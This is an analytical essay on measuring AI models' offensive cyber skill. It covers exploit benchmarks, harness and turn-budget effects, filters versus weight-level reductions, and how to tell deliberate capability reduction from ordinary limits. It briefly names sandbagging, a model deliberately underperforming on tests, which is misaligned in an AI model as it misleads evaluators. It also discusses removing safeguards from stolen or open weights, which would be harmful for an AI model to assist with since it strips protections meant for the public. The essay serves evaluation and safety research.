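Filters are much easier to change than weights. Two days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic updated its system card to describe a different safeguard, under which requests about developing frontier AI models fell back to an Opus model. Retraining a model of this size would take far longer. A company that discovers an attack can tighten its filters just as quickly, or withdraw the product, as Anthropic did for a time with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But filters are also a weaker commitment, because the company can loosen them quickly too, while restoring a skill missing from the weights takes further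 training.

Filters can also be more precise than changes to the weights, because they can take into account who is asking and what the request contains. The same model can search source code for anyone but write exploits only for an approved red team. Changing the weights can't separate users, and it may damage ordinary programming skills that overlap with attack skills. Anthropic says that in sessions without fallback, Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5. If its filters wrongly flag a request, the user gets a notice, whereas a programmer using a weakened model may never learn why its answer was poor.

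The main advantage of blocking for defenders is that the developer can lift the block, as the access programmes do. But those programmes take time and expose members to monitoring, and some defenders will never qualify. Defenders can use a model with reduced skill without applying, but it is less useful to those who would have applied.

Filters and fallback are unsuitable as the main protection for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. Closed models have a similar problem if their weights are stolen. In its discussion of biological risks, Anthropic acknowledges that a highly capable state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unfiltered abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Those weights also contain the model's cyber skill, which filters would no longer restrict after a theft. If the developer had reduced that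 skill, the thief would at least have to restore it.

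## How offensive cyber skill is tested

Testers measure a model's offensive cyber capability by giving it tasks in an isolated environment and counting its successes. Some tests require the model only to crash a program, while others require a working exploit or a complete attack on a network. Two models can therefore score about the same on one test and very differently on another.

| Test | What the model gets | What it must do | How testers score it |
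|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | A security puzzle from a competition | Find a hidden string, the flag | Share of puzzles solved |
| CyberGym | An open-source program and a short description of a known flaw | Write an input that triggers the flaw | Share of 1,507 flaws reproduced |
| ExploitBench | V8's source code, a description of a known flaw and its patch | Turn the flaw into control of the program | Up to 16 marks on each of 41 flaws |
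| ExploitGym | A program's code, a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it | Run code without permission and read a secret | Share of 898 tasks solved |
| The Last Ones | A starting point in a simulated company network | Carry out a 32-step attack | Steps completed, and whether the model finishes |

### Puzzles and crashes

Cybench has 40 puzzles from four capture-the-flag contests, in which players might break a cipher or a small, deliberately flawed program to reach the flag. The puzzles are easy to grade, but the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out two weaknesses. The model is told exactly what to look for, which a real attacker often doesn't know, and its training data may have included published solutions.

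Cybench no longer separates the best models. Anthropic ran 35 of its puzzles, and Mythos Preview solved every one on all ten tries. Anthropic also found that its grader had marked some correct answers as wrong, so some older scores may be too low.

CyberGym uses real flaws from 188 open-source projects, so it is closer to an attacker's work. But Lee and Brumley (2026) object in *ExploitBench* that it counts a crash as success, when a crash is only an early step towards an exploit. CyberGym is also becoming less useful for ranking the strongest models. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and its successor, Mythos 5, scored 83.8%, although Mythos Preview wrote a full Firefox exploit in 72.4% of trials and Mythos 5 did so in 88.4%. CyberGym was not among the five cyber tests Anthropic listed for Opus 5 in July 2026.

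### Building an exploit

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets after it has found the flaw. Its 16 marks fall into five levels:

1. running the flawed code;
2. triggering the flaw;
3. controlling memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off region that holds a web page's objects;
4. reading or writing memory outside the sandbox;
5. taking control of the program and running the attacker's own code.

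The grader is an ordinary program, so no AI model has to judge whether an exploit works. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the grader hides a random number at some address and checks that the exploit returns it. It repeats such checks three times with different memory layouts, and the exploit must pass every time. For the top mark, the exploit must make the operating system rename the program's main thread to a random string, which JavaScript alone can't do.

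Lee and Brumley tested nine models, and all nine got the flawed code to run on almost every task, which is fairly easy because the patch shows where the flaw is. In the standard set-up, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws, while the eight publicly available models never did. Opus 4.7 controlled memory inside the sandbox on 12 flaws but never escaped it. A pass-or-fail test of complete exploits would have given it zero, the same score as the much weaker Haiku 4.5, which never got past triggering a flaw.

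The strongest models have since come close to the maximum score on ExploitBench, and GPT-6 Astra has the full 100 in the scores Moonshot published. The test can still separate models below Astra, but it can't show how much better a future model is than it.

ExploitGym can measure further improvement better, since Astra scored only 42.4 on it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes 520 tasks from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model being tested has two hours to obtain a secret that it can read only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. A second AI model then reads the record of the attempt and rejects it if the exploit used a flaw other than the intended one or copied a published exploit.

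This check matters because models have sometimes memorized old attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs when asked to exploit certain known Linux flaws.

### Attacking a network

The Last Ones tests whether a model can keep an attack going through 32 steps. On a task this long, a small difference in reliability can have a large effect on the final score. Suppose a model completes each step with probability p, and a single failure ends the attack. It then finishes with probability

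p³².

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model must complete each one to reach the next. Without retries, a model with a 97% chance of completing each step finishes the whole attack about 38% of the time, compared with only 3% for a model with a 90% chance. The first model finishes about 11 times as often but completes only a little over twice as many steps on average (20 compared with 9). In practice, a model can often retry a failed step, which makes the difference smaller. A report should give both the average number of steps and the share of complete attacks, since either figure alone could mislead.

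Simulated networks of this kind are becoming easier for the best models. AISI's 8 out of 10 result for an early Opus 5 shows that a strong model can now take over an undefended company network fairly reliably. The security firm Irregular has a harder test called FrontierCyber, in which models look for vulnerabilities in real targets without a fixed route to follow. Kimi K3 made progress on FrontierCyber but had no verified solution, although it solved part of Irregular's multi-stage CyScenarioBench.

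### How the choice of test changes the gap

Anthropic's best-known figures on exploit writing come from tests on Firefox 147. In the first, Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 several hundred times on flaws the model had found in the browser and got two working exploits, at a cost of about $4,000.

Anthropic then turned the experiment into a benchmark. The model gets five tries at each of 50 groups of crashes, all found by Opus 4.6, for 250 trials. In each trial, it must choose a promising crash and build an exploit that copies a secret file. It earns half a mark for partial control of the program and a full mark for running its own code. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote working exploits in 181 trials, or 72.4%, and gained partial control in 29 more. Anthropic's later comparison with Opus 4.8 gave a slightly lower figure, 70.8%. The test leaves out the browser's process sandbox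 and other defences, so these exploits would not be enough to take over a real user's computer.

Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two, but their scores on CyberGym were much closer. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* gives 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. The table shows how the gap between the two models varies with the measure. The OSS-Fuzz rows come from Anthropic's test, which grades crashes in open-source programs on five levels of severity.

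| Measure | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, as first reported | 83.1% | 66.6% | 1.2 |
| OSS-Fuzz, two mildest grades of crash | 595 | about 250 to 275 | just over 2 |
| Firefox, different flaws exploited | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Firefox, partial control included | 84% | 15.2% | 5.5 |
| ExploitGym, by any route | 226 | 36 | 6.3 |
| ExploitGym, by the intended flaw | 157 | 15 | 10.5 |
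| Firefox, working exploits | 181 | 2 | about 90 |
| OSS-Fuzz, full control of the program | 10 | 0 | none |

The gap tends to grow as the required result becomes harder to achieve. An exploit needs several steps to succeed in sequence, so a model that is somewhat worse at each step will finish far less often, as in the 32-step example. CyberGym requires only the beginning of that sequence.

Scores also depend on which exploits count as successes. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) includes exploits of unintended flaws in the 226 and 36 successes it reports on ExploitGym. An attacker could use any flaw that works, so this count is arguably the better guide to danger. The stricter count, which excludes those exploits, is better for checking whether a model can exploit a particular flaw.

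The Firefox ratio of 90 should be read more cautiously than the others. Opus 4.6's two exploits came from the earlier experiment that Anthropic later turned into a benchmark. *Overview*, an online summary of the system card, reports benchmark scores of 15.2% for Opus 4.6 and 84% for Mythos Preview. The 84% includes cases of partial control. If the 15.2% does too, Opus 4.6 gained partial control much more often than its two full exploits suggest.

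Almost all of the 181 successes used the same two flaws, because Mythos Preview kept picking those two whichever group of crashes it started from. When Anthropic removed both flaws, Mythos Preview stayed ahead, and the weaker Sonnet 4.6 unexpectedly improved. After reading a few records, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet had been spending its time on those two flaws, which it could recognise as promising but couldn't exploit. Changing the set of tasks can thus raise one model's score while making the test harder for another.

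The most useful test for measuring a deliberate reduction in skill is one on which the unreduced model scores somewhere in the middle. If the unreduced model solves almost nothing, its score can barely fall, and if the test is so easy that the reduced model still solves everything, the score doesn't fall at all.

### A change of harness and a new score

Elicitation can substantially change a model's score. Anthropic reported in a footnote to the Opus 4.7 announcement that new harness settings raised Opus 4.6's CyberGym score from 66.6 to 73.8, meaning the same model reproduced about 109 more of the 1,507 flaws. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the difference is under two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 7.2-point rise.

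The revision shrinks Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 from 16.5 points to 9.3. Part of that change may be artificial, because the footnote gives a new score only for Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview's score might also rise under the new settings.

Such a revision can reverse a conclusion about whether a developer has weakened a model. If a successor to Opus 4.6 scored 70 with the new settings, it would look stronger than Opus 4.6 when compared with the old score of 66.6, but weaker when compared with the revised score of 73.8. Only the comparison with 73.8 would use the same settings for both models.

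A change to the harness can help one model and hurt another, enough to reverse their ranking. Lee and Brumley added coaching messages to ExploitBench that told a model to submit its work, plan its remaining turns, or continue if it had stopped early. With coaching, GPT-5.5 controlled memory inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, while failures in its connection to the test roughly tripled.

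GPT-5.5 also ran in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. There it wrote one complete exploit, after writing none in the other two set-ups, and the average run cost $10 instead of $51. The difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was still much larger than the effect of the harness. Harness effects are a more serious problem when two models are close in skill, as a released model and its unweakened version may be.

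### Time, turns and repeated attempts

A test with a small turn budget can miss a skill that takes many turns to use. On the flaws that Mythos Preview fully exploited in ExploitBench, it usually controlled memory inside the sandbox by about turn 60 but needed 110 to 200 turns to finish the exploit. If Lee and Brumley had stopped each run after 100 turns, Mythos Preview would have finished few exploits or none, and its results would have looked much more like those of the public models.

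A larger budget doesn't help every model. The weaker models in that test got stuck at many different points, often with plenty of turns left. But Anthropic reports that in outside tests on simulated networks, an early version of Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the token limit. Its failure to complete a simulated industrial system within that limit is therefore weak evidence that it couldn't have done so with more tokens. Another reason for caution is that Mythos Preview completed a simulated industrial network in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests, though the two networks may not have been the same.

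The unit of the budget also affects the results. ExploitGym limits time, so a model on a slow server gets fewer actions. Lee and Brumley say that some models got about eight times as many turns as others within the two hours, so they chose to limit turns. A limit on spending would favour models with low prices.

A model may also stop before it runs out of time. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 solved 15 tasks in an average of 67 minutes per attempt, while Opus 4.7 solved 7, worked for only 14 minutes per task on average and made about a fifth as many model calls. Anthropic's effort to reduce Opus 4.7's skill may have caused the lower score, but with so few successes, the difference could also be due to chance. Different teams may also have run the two models, since Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 itself. A record of each attempt would help show whether Opus 4.7 gave up, refused or had a technical fault, and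 so help distinguish a deliberate reduction from an ordinary limit.

The number of attempts can change a score just as much. In the standard ExploitBench set-up, where each model had three runs per flaw and its best results counted, Mythos Preview produced 18 complete exploits, or 44%. Cheng and colleagues combined those runs with the coached ones and got 21, or 51%. EconoTimes counted 56 successes in 410 single attempts, or 13.7%, though other conditions may also have differed. Success within k attempts better measures what a patient attacker could do, while the single-attempt rate is more relevant to someone who will be caught after one failure.

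Scores on small tests also depend a lot on chance. If the 41 flaws in ExploitBench are treated as a random sample, the 95% range around a score of 44% runs from roughly 29% to 59%. The chart in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows such ranges for its ExploitBench scores, which makes it easier to see which differences are too small to trust.

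### Hints and defences

Each hint a test gives leaves the model with less work to do. ExploitBench provides the patch. ExploitGym normally withholds the patch but provides an input that triggers the flaw, and Moonshot's xdev-bench-hard gives a short hint. A model that is good at exploiting flaws but bad at finding them could do well on all three tests and still be of little use to an attacker who has no such hints.

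Success rates also depend on the target's defences. ExploitGym's main results come from programs with standard defences, such as the random placement of code and data in memory, switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched these defences on, success rates fell substantially, although some exploits still worked. ExploitBench keeps V8's sandbox on throughout, so although both benchmarks contain V8 tasks, a model's success rates on the two aren't directly comparable.

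### Safeguards and refusals

A low score may also mean that something stopped the model from trying. The Frontier Model Forum says developers often test a model before adding safeguards, to measure the most it can do, and again afterwards, to see how much the safeguards prevent. Wang and colleagues used special access to test models with safeguards disabled.

Suppose the safeguards block a share q of the tasks and the tester counts each block as a failure. If the model would solve a share p of the remaining tasks, its score is

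S = (1 − q)·p.

A model that can solve 40% of the tasks scores 30% if its safeguards block a quarter of the ones it can solve. A model with no safeguards that can solve only 30% gets the same score. If the developer released the first model's weights, an attacker could remove the safeguards and immediately recover the missing ten points. The second model would have to become more skilled to reach 40%.

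The tester can estimate p, the success rate without blocking, by dividing the score by 1 − q, where q is the share of tasks blocked. This works only if the blocked tasks are about as hard as the others. Filters may block mainly the tasks that lead to complete exploits, which are also the hardest, and the estimate would then be too high. Rerunning the whole test with safeguards off is much more reliable, although refusals trained into the model may remain.

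Safeguards can also lower scores on tests outside cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that the software company Zapier ran Opus 5.5 on a test called AutomationBench without fallback and counted every intervention by the safeguards as a failure. Anthropic says customers would get better results in practice.

### What a report must state

Before anyone compares two cyber scores, the reports behind them should give:

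- the exact model version, and which filters, trained refusals or fallback were active;
- the tasks, the hints and the defences switched on in the target;
- the result that counts as success, and any credit for partial progress;
- the harness, including its tools and any coaching;
- the limit on turns, tokens or time, and how much of it the model used;
- the number of attempts per task, and whether the score is an average or the best result;
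- the number of runs that ended in a refusal, a block or a technical fault, and how the tester scored them;
- the range of scores that chance alone could produce.

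## Telling a deliberate reduction from an ordinary limit

Even a carefully reported cyber score is not enough to determine why a model got it. According to Anthropic, with safeguards off, Mythos Preview reproduced 83.1% of the flaws in CyberGym and Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1%. Anthropic had tried to make Opus 4.7 worse at this kind of work, but Opus 4.7 is also less capable in general, so some of the 10-point gap, perhaps all of it, would exist without that effort.

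### The gap as a sum

Mythos Preview is a stronger sibling of Opus 4.7, meaning a more capable model from the same developer. Let M be the stronger sibling's cyber score, C₁ the released model's score, and C₀ the score the released model would have had without the reduction. Then

M − C₁ = (M − C₀) + (C₀ − C₁).

Opus 4.7 scored 73.1, 10 points below the other model's 83.1. Anyone can calculate that gap, but dividing it into an ordinary difference between the models and a deliberate reduction requires the score Opus 4.7 would have had without the reduction, which is unknown. If that score was 81, the ordinary gap is 2.1 points and the reduction is 7.9. If it was 73.1, the experiment had no effect and the whole gap is ordinary.

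All these scores have to be measured with the models' filters off, since Opus 4.7 reproduced only 7.1% of the CyberGym flaws with its filters on. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, could also lower C₁, but the model would be causing that drop rather than the developer.

Measuring C₀ directly would require a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the reduction. Outsiders don't have one, so they must estimate C₀ from other models, and the estimate depends heavily on which models and tests they choose.

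### Opus 4.7 beside Mythos Preview

One way to estimate C₀ is to assume that, without a deliberate reduction, Opus 4.7 would have trailed Mythos Preview by as much on cyber tasks as it does on other tasks.

Percentage points are a poor unit for this because a few points mean more near the top of the scale. A model that improves from 87.6% to 93.9% gains 6.3 points but halves its failure rate. A better unit is the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar scale to compare models' cyber skills. NIST explains that a 400-point rise on CAISI's scale means ten times the odds of solving a task.

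The table compares the two models on CyberGym, three programming tests and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The terminal-coding scores come from Kami Labs' *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks*.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 83.1 | 73.1 | 10.0 | 0.59 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8 | 64.3 | 13.5 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 0.78 |
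| Terminal coding | 82 | 69.4 | 12.6 | 0.70 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7 | 54.7 | 10.0 | 0.42 |

In log-odds, the gap on CyberGym is smaller than the gaps on all three programming benchmarks. If Opus 4.7 had trailed on CyberGym by as much as it does on SWE-bench Pro, it would have scored 71.6, slightly below its actual 73.1. Using the smaller gap on Humanity's Last Exam instead gives an expected score of 76.4, and a deliberate reduction could explain the 3.3-point difference. This comparison shows no sign of a large reduction.

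Results on the harder cyber tests are very different. On the Firefox test, Mythos Preview gained at least partial control of the program in 86.8% of trials and Opus 4.7 in 35.2%, a gap of 2.5 in log-odds, which is more than three times the largest programming gap. This gap doesn't by itself show the effect of Anthropic's experiment, because Anthropic's other models also trail Mythos Preview on these tests, and Anthropic announced no reduction for any of them.

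| Test, safeguards off | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, % | 65.2 | 73.8 | 73.1 | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Firefox, full exploits, % | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 70.8 |
| ExploitBench without coaching, marks out of 16 | 3.37 | — | 3.46 | 5.02 | 9.55 |

Opus 4.6 wrote even fewer full Firefox exploits than Opus 4.7 did. Mythos Preview is the unusual model, and Anthropic describes it as a step change in cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says the capability gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is larger than the gaps between earlier releases. thezvi notes that Opus 4.7 falls almost exactly on the trend line of Anthropic's overall capability index, while Mythos Preview is above it, which he attributes to Mythos Preview's greater size.

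In the table, Opus 4.7's narrow lead over Sonnet 4.6 on ExploitBench looks odd, because Opus 4.7 was well ahead on CyberGym and at gaining partial control of Firefox. A reduction aimed mainly at exploit writing could produce this, but so could chance, since ExploitBench has only 41 vulnerabilities.

The gap on an outside test falls between these extremes. Mythos Preview passed an average of 68.6% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Opus 4.7 passed 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The difference is 0.84 in log-odds, slightly more than the largest programming gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 52.4%, so Opus 4.7 was less than four points behind a rival's ordinary release.

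The choice of sibling also matters because "Mythos Preview" refers to more than one model. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in training), which completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had completed before. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview can therefore grow even if Opus 4.7 doesn't change.

### Opus 4.7 beside Opus 4.6

Another way to estimate C₀ is to start from the previous model and assume that its cyber skill would have improved as much as its other skills. Programming clearly improved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. For example, Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained* reports a rise from 80.8% to 87.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The CyberGym score fell from 73.8% (the revised score for Opus 4.6) to 73.1%. With about 1,500 tasks, a drop this small is well within chance, so the cyber score did not meaningfully change.

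A model's skill may have been reduced even if its score stayed flat, because the score should have risen. The next table estimates the expected rise by applying the change in log-odds on each general test to Opus 4.6's CyberGym score. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds information on the web, and its scores come from the personal blog cyber-koscak-ai.pages.dev.

| General test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Predicted CyberGym score | Implied reduction in points |
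|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.8 | 87.6 | 82.5 | 9.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.4 | 64.3 | 81.6 | 8.5 |
| Terminal coding | 65.4 | 69.4 | 77.2 | 4.1 |
| BrowseComp | 83.7 | 79.3 | 67.8 | −5.3 |

The two SWE-bench tests imply a reduction of about nine points, nearly as large as the gap to Mythos Preview. Terminal coding, which is arguably closer to what a model does in a cyber test, implies a reduction less than half that size. BrowseComp implies that Anthropic made the model better at cyber tasks, the opposite of its experiment's aim.

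The score on BrowseComp, which tests web search, fell by 4.4 points, six times the fall on CyberGym. Kami Labs argues that both falls, and the modest gain in terminal coding, are almost certainly intentional because all three skills are useful to an attacker. But Anthropic said only that it had tried to weaken cyber capabilities, not web search, and the same argument could explain almost any weak result. The BrowseComp result more likely shows that scores sometimes fall from one release to the next without anyone intending it.

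Results on other cyber tests are mixed, but they show that Anthropic did not hold back every attack skill. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored 96% on Cybench, which left almost no room to improve. On the Firefox test, full exploits rose only from two to three in 250 trials (0.8% to 1.2%). But thezvi reports that partial exploits rose from 22.8% to 45.2%, a much larger gain than on either SWE-bench test. Anthropic later gave a lower figure for Opus 4.7, 35.2%, perhaps because the set-up changed, but that is still a clear improvement on Opus 4.6. On ExploitGym, however, Opus 4.7 solved only about half as many tasks as Opus 4.6.

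If Anthropic dropped the experiment after Opus 4.7, cyber skill should have risen unusually fast in the next model, Opus 4.8. Its CyberGym score rose by 5.7 points, and its rate of full Firefox exploits rose from 1.2% to 8.8%. However, Anthropic judged the two models roughly equal on OSS-Fuzz, where Opus 4.7 reached the second-highest grade on three programs and Opus 4.8 never did. A rebound after a deliberate reduction should probably have been more consistent across the tests.

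### Why the two comparisons disagree

On CyberGym, the comparison with Mythos Preview suggests little or no reduction, while the comparison with Opus 4.6 is consistent with a reduction of up to nine points. Each comparison rests on an assumption that could easily be wrong.

The comparison with Mythos Preview is valid only if CyberGym can show how much better the stronger model is, but the strongest models score so close together on it that they may be near the highest achievable score. If, for illustration, 15% of the tasks were practically impossible, Mythos Preview would have solved 97.8% of the possible ones and Opus 4.7 would have solved 86%, a gap of about 2.0 in log-odds instead of 0.59. The cyber gap would then be far larger than the programming gaps, although the programming tests may also contain impossible tasks, which would make their gaps larger.

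The comparison also assumes that, without a deliberate reduction, Opus 4.7 would have the same balance of skills as Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview is unusually good at cyber tasks for its general ability, as its Firefox results suggest, then an unreduced Opus 4.7 would trail it by more on those tasks than on ordinary programming. Even a large cyber gap would then be poor evidence of a reduction.

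The comparison with Opus 4.6 assumes that cyber skill normally improves at the same rate as programming skill. Better programming should improve cyber skill somewhat, but there is no reason to expect the two to improve equally in every release. Anthropic may have spent most of its effort on long programming tasks, and the model may have learned little from them about reproducing flaws from a short description.

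The harness may also have contributed to the flat score. The CyberGym settings that brought out more of Opus 4.6's skill may suit Opus 4.7 less well. In its release announcement, Anthropic warned that Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally than earlier models and advised users to retune their prompts and harnesses. If the CyberGym harness needed retuning and didn't get it, the test setup explains part of the flat score.

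The public figures are consistent with a reduction of zero to about nine points on CyberGym. They don't support treating the 10-point gap to Mythos Preview as the size of the reduction. A reduction near nine points would also be hard to reconcile with Opus 4.7's progress on partial Firefox exploits, unless the experiment affected some attack skills much more than others.

### A wide gap without an announced reduction

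A model can score far below its rivals on cyber tasks even when its developer has announced no attempt to weaken it. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, soon after Moonshot released it. The Decoder reports that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The gap is 1.9 in log-odds, three times the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on CyberGym.

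The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four separate parts, which an expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the most capable models finished six or seven times.

K3 ran its own code on none of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the leading models did so on 20 on average, so the gap is not just chance. Refusals don't explain it either, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks. However, the agencies ran only a small selection of tests because of the way K3 was hosted, so their estimate of its overall cyber skill is based on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than those for other models.

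### Why K3 trailed

The simplest explanation is that open models usually trail closed ones, and K3 arrived just after the closed models had made a large jump. AISI had measured the usual delay by matching each open model to the older closed models with the most similar performance. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, GLM-5.2 was closest to Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro fell between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, from August and November 2025. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

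If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, K3, released on July 16, should match closed models from between mid-December and mid-March. Mythos Preview came out in April, and before then no model seems to have been able to run its own code on ExploitBench. Even Opus 4.7, also released in April, never did so in Lee and Brumley's tests. K3's score of zero is therefore about what one would expect from the usual delay. AISI had cautioned, though, that its estimate of the delay couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

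This explanation describes a measured pattern but doesn't identify what holds open models back, which could be computing power, data, training methods or all of these.

The Decoder proposes a more specific cause, distillation (training one model on another's answers). Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very few exploits. A model trained on it could match leading models on general tests and still do badly at attacks. If this is right, Anthropic's filters accidentally weakened a competitor's model, and the weakness is an ordinary limit because nobody at Moonshot intended it.

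The mechanism is plausible, but this part of the explanation is conjecture. Kratsios made an allegation about how Moonshot trained K3, and The Decoder added the idea about missing exploits. The Decoder also treats the test results as support for the idea, but the idea was meant to explain those results, so they are weak as separate evidence. Fable 5 came out in June, so Moonshot had at most about six weeks to use its answers, although answers from older Claude models could have had the same omission.

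Some findings fit the distillation explanation poorly. Irregular ran its own copy of K3 and found that the model solved challenges in browser exploitation and memory corruption, and was particularly good at adapting published exploit techniques to new environments. A model that had seen almost no attack material would struggle to do that, though K3 may have learned it from ordinary web pages. A better test would compare K3's performance on requests that Anthropic's filters block with its performance on equally hard requests that they let through. If distillation caused the weakness, K3 should be much weaker on the blocked requests.

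Irregular explains the gap differently, concluding that K3 trails the closed models less in basic security knowledge than in its ability to keep a long operation going, recover from setbacks and turn partial progress into a verified result. K3's one complete attack on The Last Ones supports this, because it shows that K3 can carry out every required step at least some of the time. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attack, finishing one attempt in ten would require 93% reliability on each step, and finishing six or seven would require nearly 99%. A modest difference in reliability could therefore produce most of the gap on this test.

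Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, also fits Irregular's account, since it improved greatly on K3 even with security material removed from its later training. K3 may have mostly lacked general practice at long tasks. Irregular's conclusion is a judgement based on watching K3 work, and nobody has tested it by improving K3's reliability alone.

Moonshot could also have weakened K3 without saying so. The scores can't rule this out, since a secret reduction and a general limit can produce the same results. But there is no positive evidence for a secret reduction, and K3 beat GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model at cyber tasks, on both of the agencies' tests. Moonshot also publicised its restraint with K3.1 Pro, so it would have had good reason to publicise any restraint with K3.

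K3 shows why it is risky to judge Opus 4.7 or Hy4 by a performance gap alone. Someone who knew only K3's ExploitBench scores and had read that Chinese developers were reducing their models' hacking skills could easily have concluded that Moonshot had weakened it.

### What a developer can offer as evidence

A developer's statement is the weakest evidence that a reduction was deliberate, but it has some value because a company that lies about its training risks exposure by its own staff. A specific statement is riskier to fake than a vague one. Moonshot named the training stages from which it removed material, while Anthropic said only that it had experimented with reducing some cyber capabilities. Others tend to overstate even that claim when they repeat it. The Decoder, for example, ran the heading "Anthropic deliberately throttles cyber capabilities" above a passage saying that the company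 had experimentally tried to reduce some of them.

Comparing the model with a stronger sibling is somewhat better, since it at least involves measurement. If a developer says that it greatly weakened a model's attack skills, but the model almost matches its sibling on hard exploit tests, the claim is probably wrong. A large gap can't confirm the claim, though, for the reasons that apply to Opus 4.7. Adding the previous model and several general tests makes the comparison more informative, mostly by showing how uncertain the answer is.

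A with-and-without comparison is much stronger because it measures C₀. Of these companies, only Moonshot has published one for a reduced model, K3.1 Pro. Such a comparison's value depends on choices the developer makes. Both versions need the same amount of training and the same elicitation, and the developer should choose the test before seeing the results. Ideally, it would train each version more than once, because two runs of the same recipe can produce models of slightly different skill.

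The test also needs enough tasks to detect a drop in performance. With one attempt per task and success rates near 50%, a tester needs about 390 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point drop, and about 1,570 for a 5-point drop. CyberGym is almost large enough to detect a 5-point drop. ExploitBench, with its 41 flaws, could reliably detect only a drop of about 31 points, though repeated attempts and partial marks help detect smaller drops.

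An outside test of both versions is the strongest evidence. The evaluator can choose tasks the developer has never seen, use the same harness, and work equally hard to bring out each version's skill. This removes most of the ways a developer could bias the results in its own favor, whether on purpose or not.

An evaluator with access to two models can measure the difference between them but can't tell what caused it. A developer that wanted to exaggerate its restraint could give the comparison version extra training in attacks, which would raise C₀ and make the reduction look larger. To rule this out, the evaluator would also have to inspect the training records, or at least a trustworthy account of them.

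Anthropic could adapt a procedure it already has for its *Alignment Risk Update*. It cuts some passages from the public version for commercial and security reasons, but shows them to an internal team and has promised to show them to some external reviewers. It will ask both groups whether the cuts were appropriate. Reviewers could read a confidential description of the Opus 4.7 experiment on the same terms and confirm what the company did, while the method stayed unpublished.

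An easier option is to have a model check the developer's account. thezvi describes how Mythos Preview reviewed Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.7, apparently with access to internal discussions, and judged it a fair summary. Drake Thomas of Anthropic thinks developers should use this method more often for claims that depend on information they can't share. Buck Shlegeris wanted to know what the model would say about summaries altered to be unreasonable. This is the right check, because a reviewer's approval is not evidence if it approves everything. Even if the model passed, the developer would still have trained it and chosen which documents it saw.

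### Who has had access to both versions

There is no public record of an outside evaluator testing both versions of Opus 4.7, K3.1 Pro or Hy4, though several evaluators have had part of what such a test requires.

AISI has come closest. It has tested both Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, which amounts to an independent sibling comparison. With CAISI, it has also tested closed American models with their outer safeguards disabled. It could therefore measure M and C₁ for Anthropic's models without relying on the company's scores. It has published nothing on a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the experiment.

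Open weights give outsiders access to only one of the two versions. Irregular could run K3 on its own machines, and anyone with enough hardware can now do the same with K3.1 Pro. Moonshot didn't publish the version that scored 90.5%, so outsiders can measure C₁ but have to take C₀ on trust.

Researchers outside the large companies have been more open. *Deep Ignorance* released both its filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone can repeat the comparison. The models are small and the subject was biology, but the release shows that this comparison, the strongest kind of evidence, is practical when the unreduced version is safe to publish.

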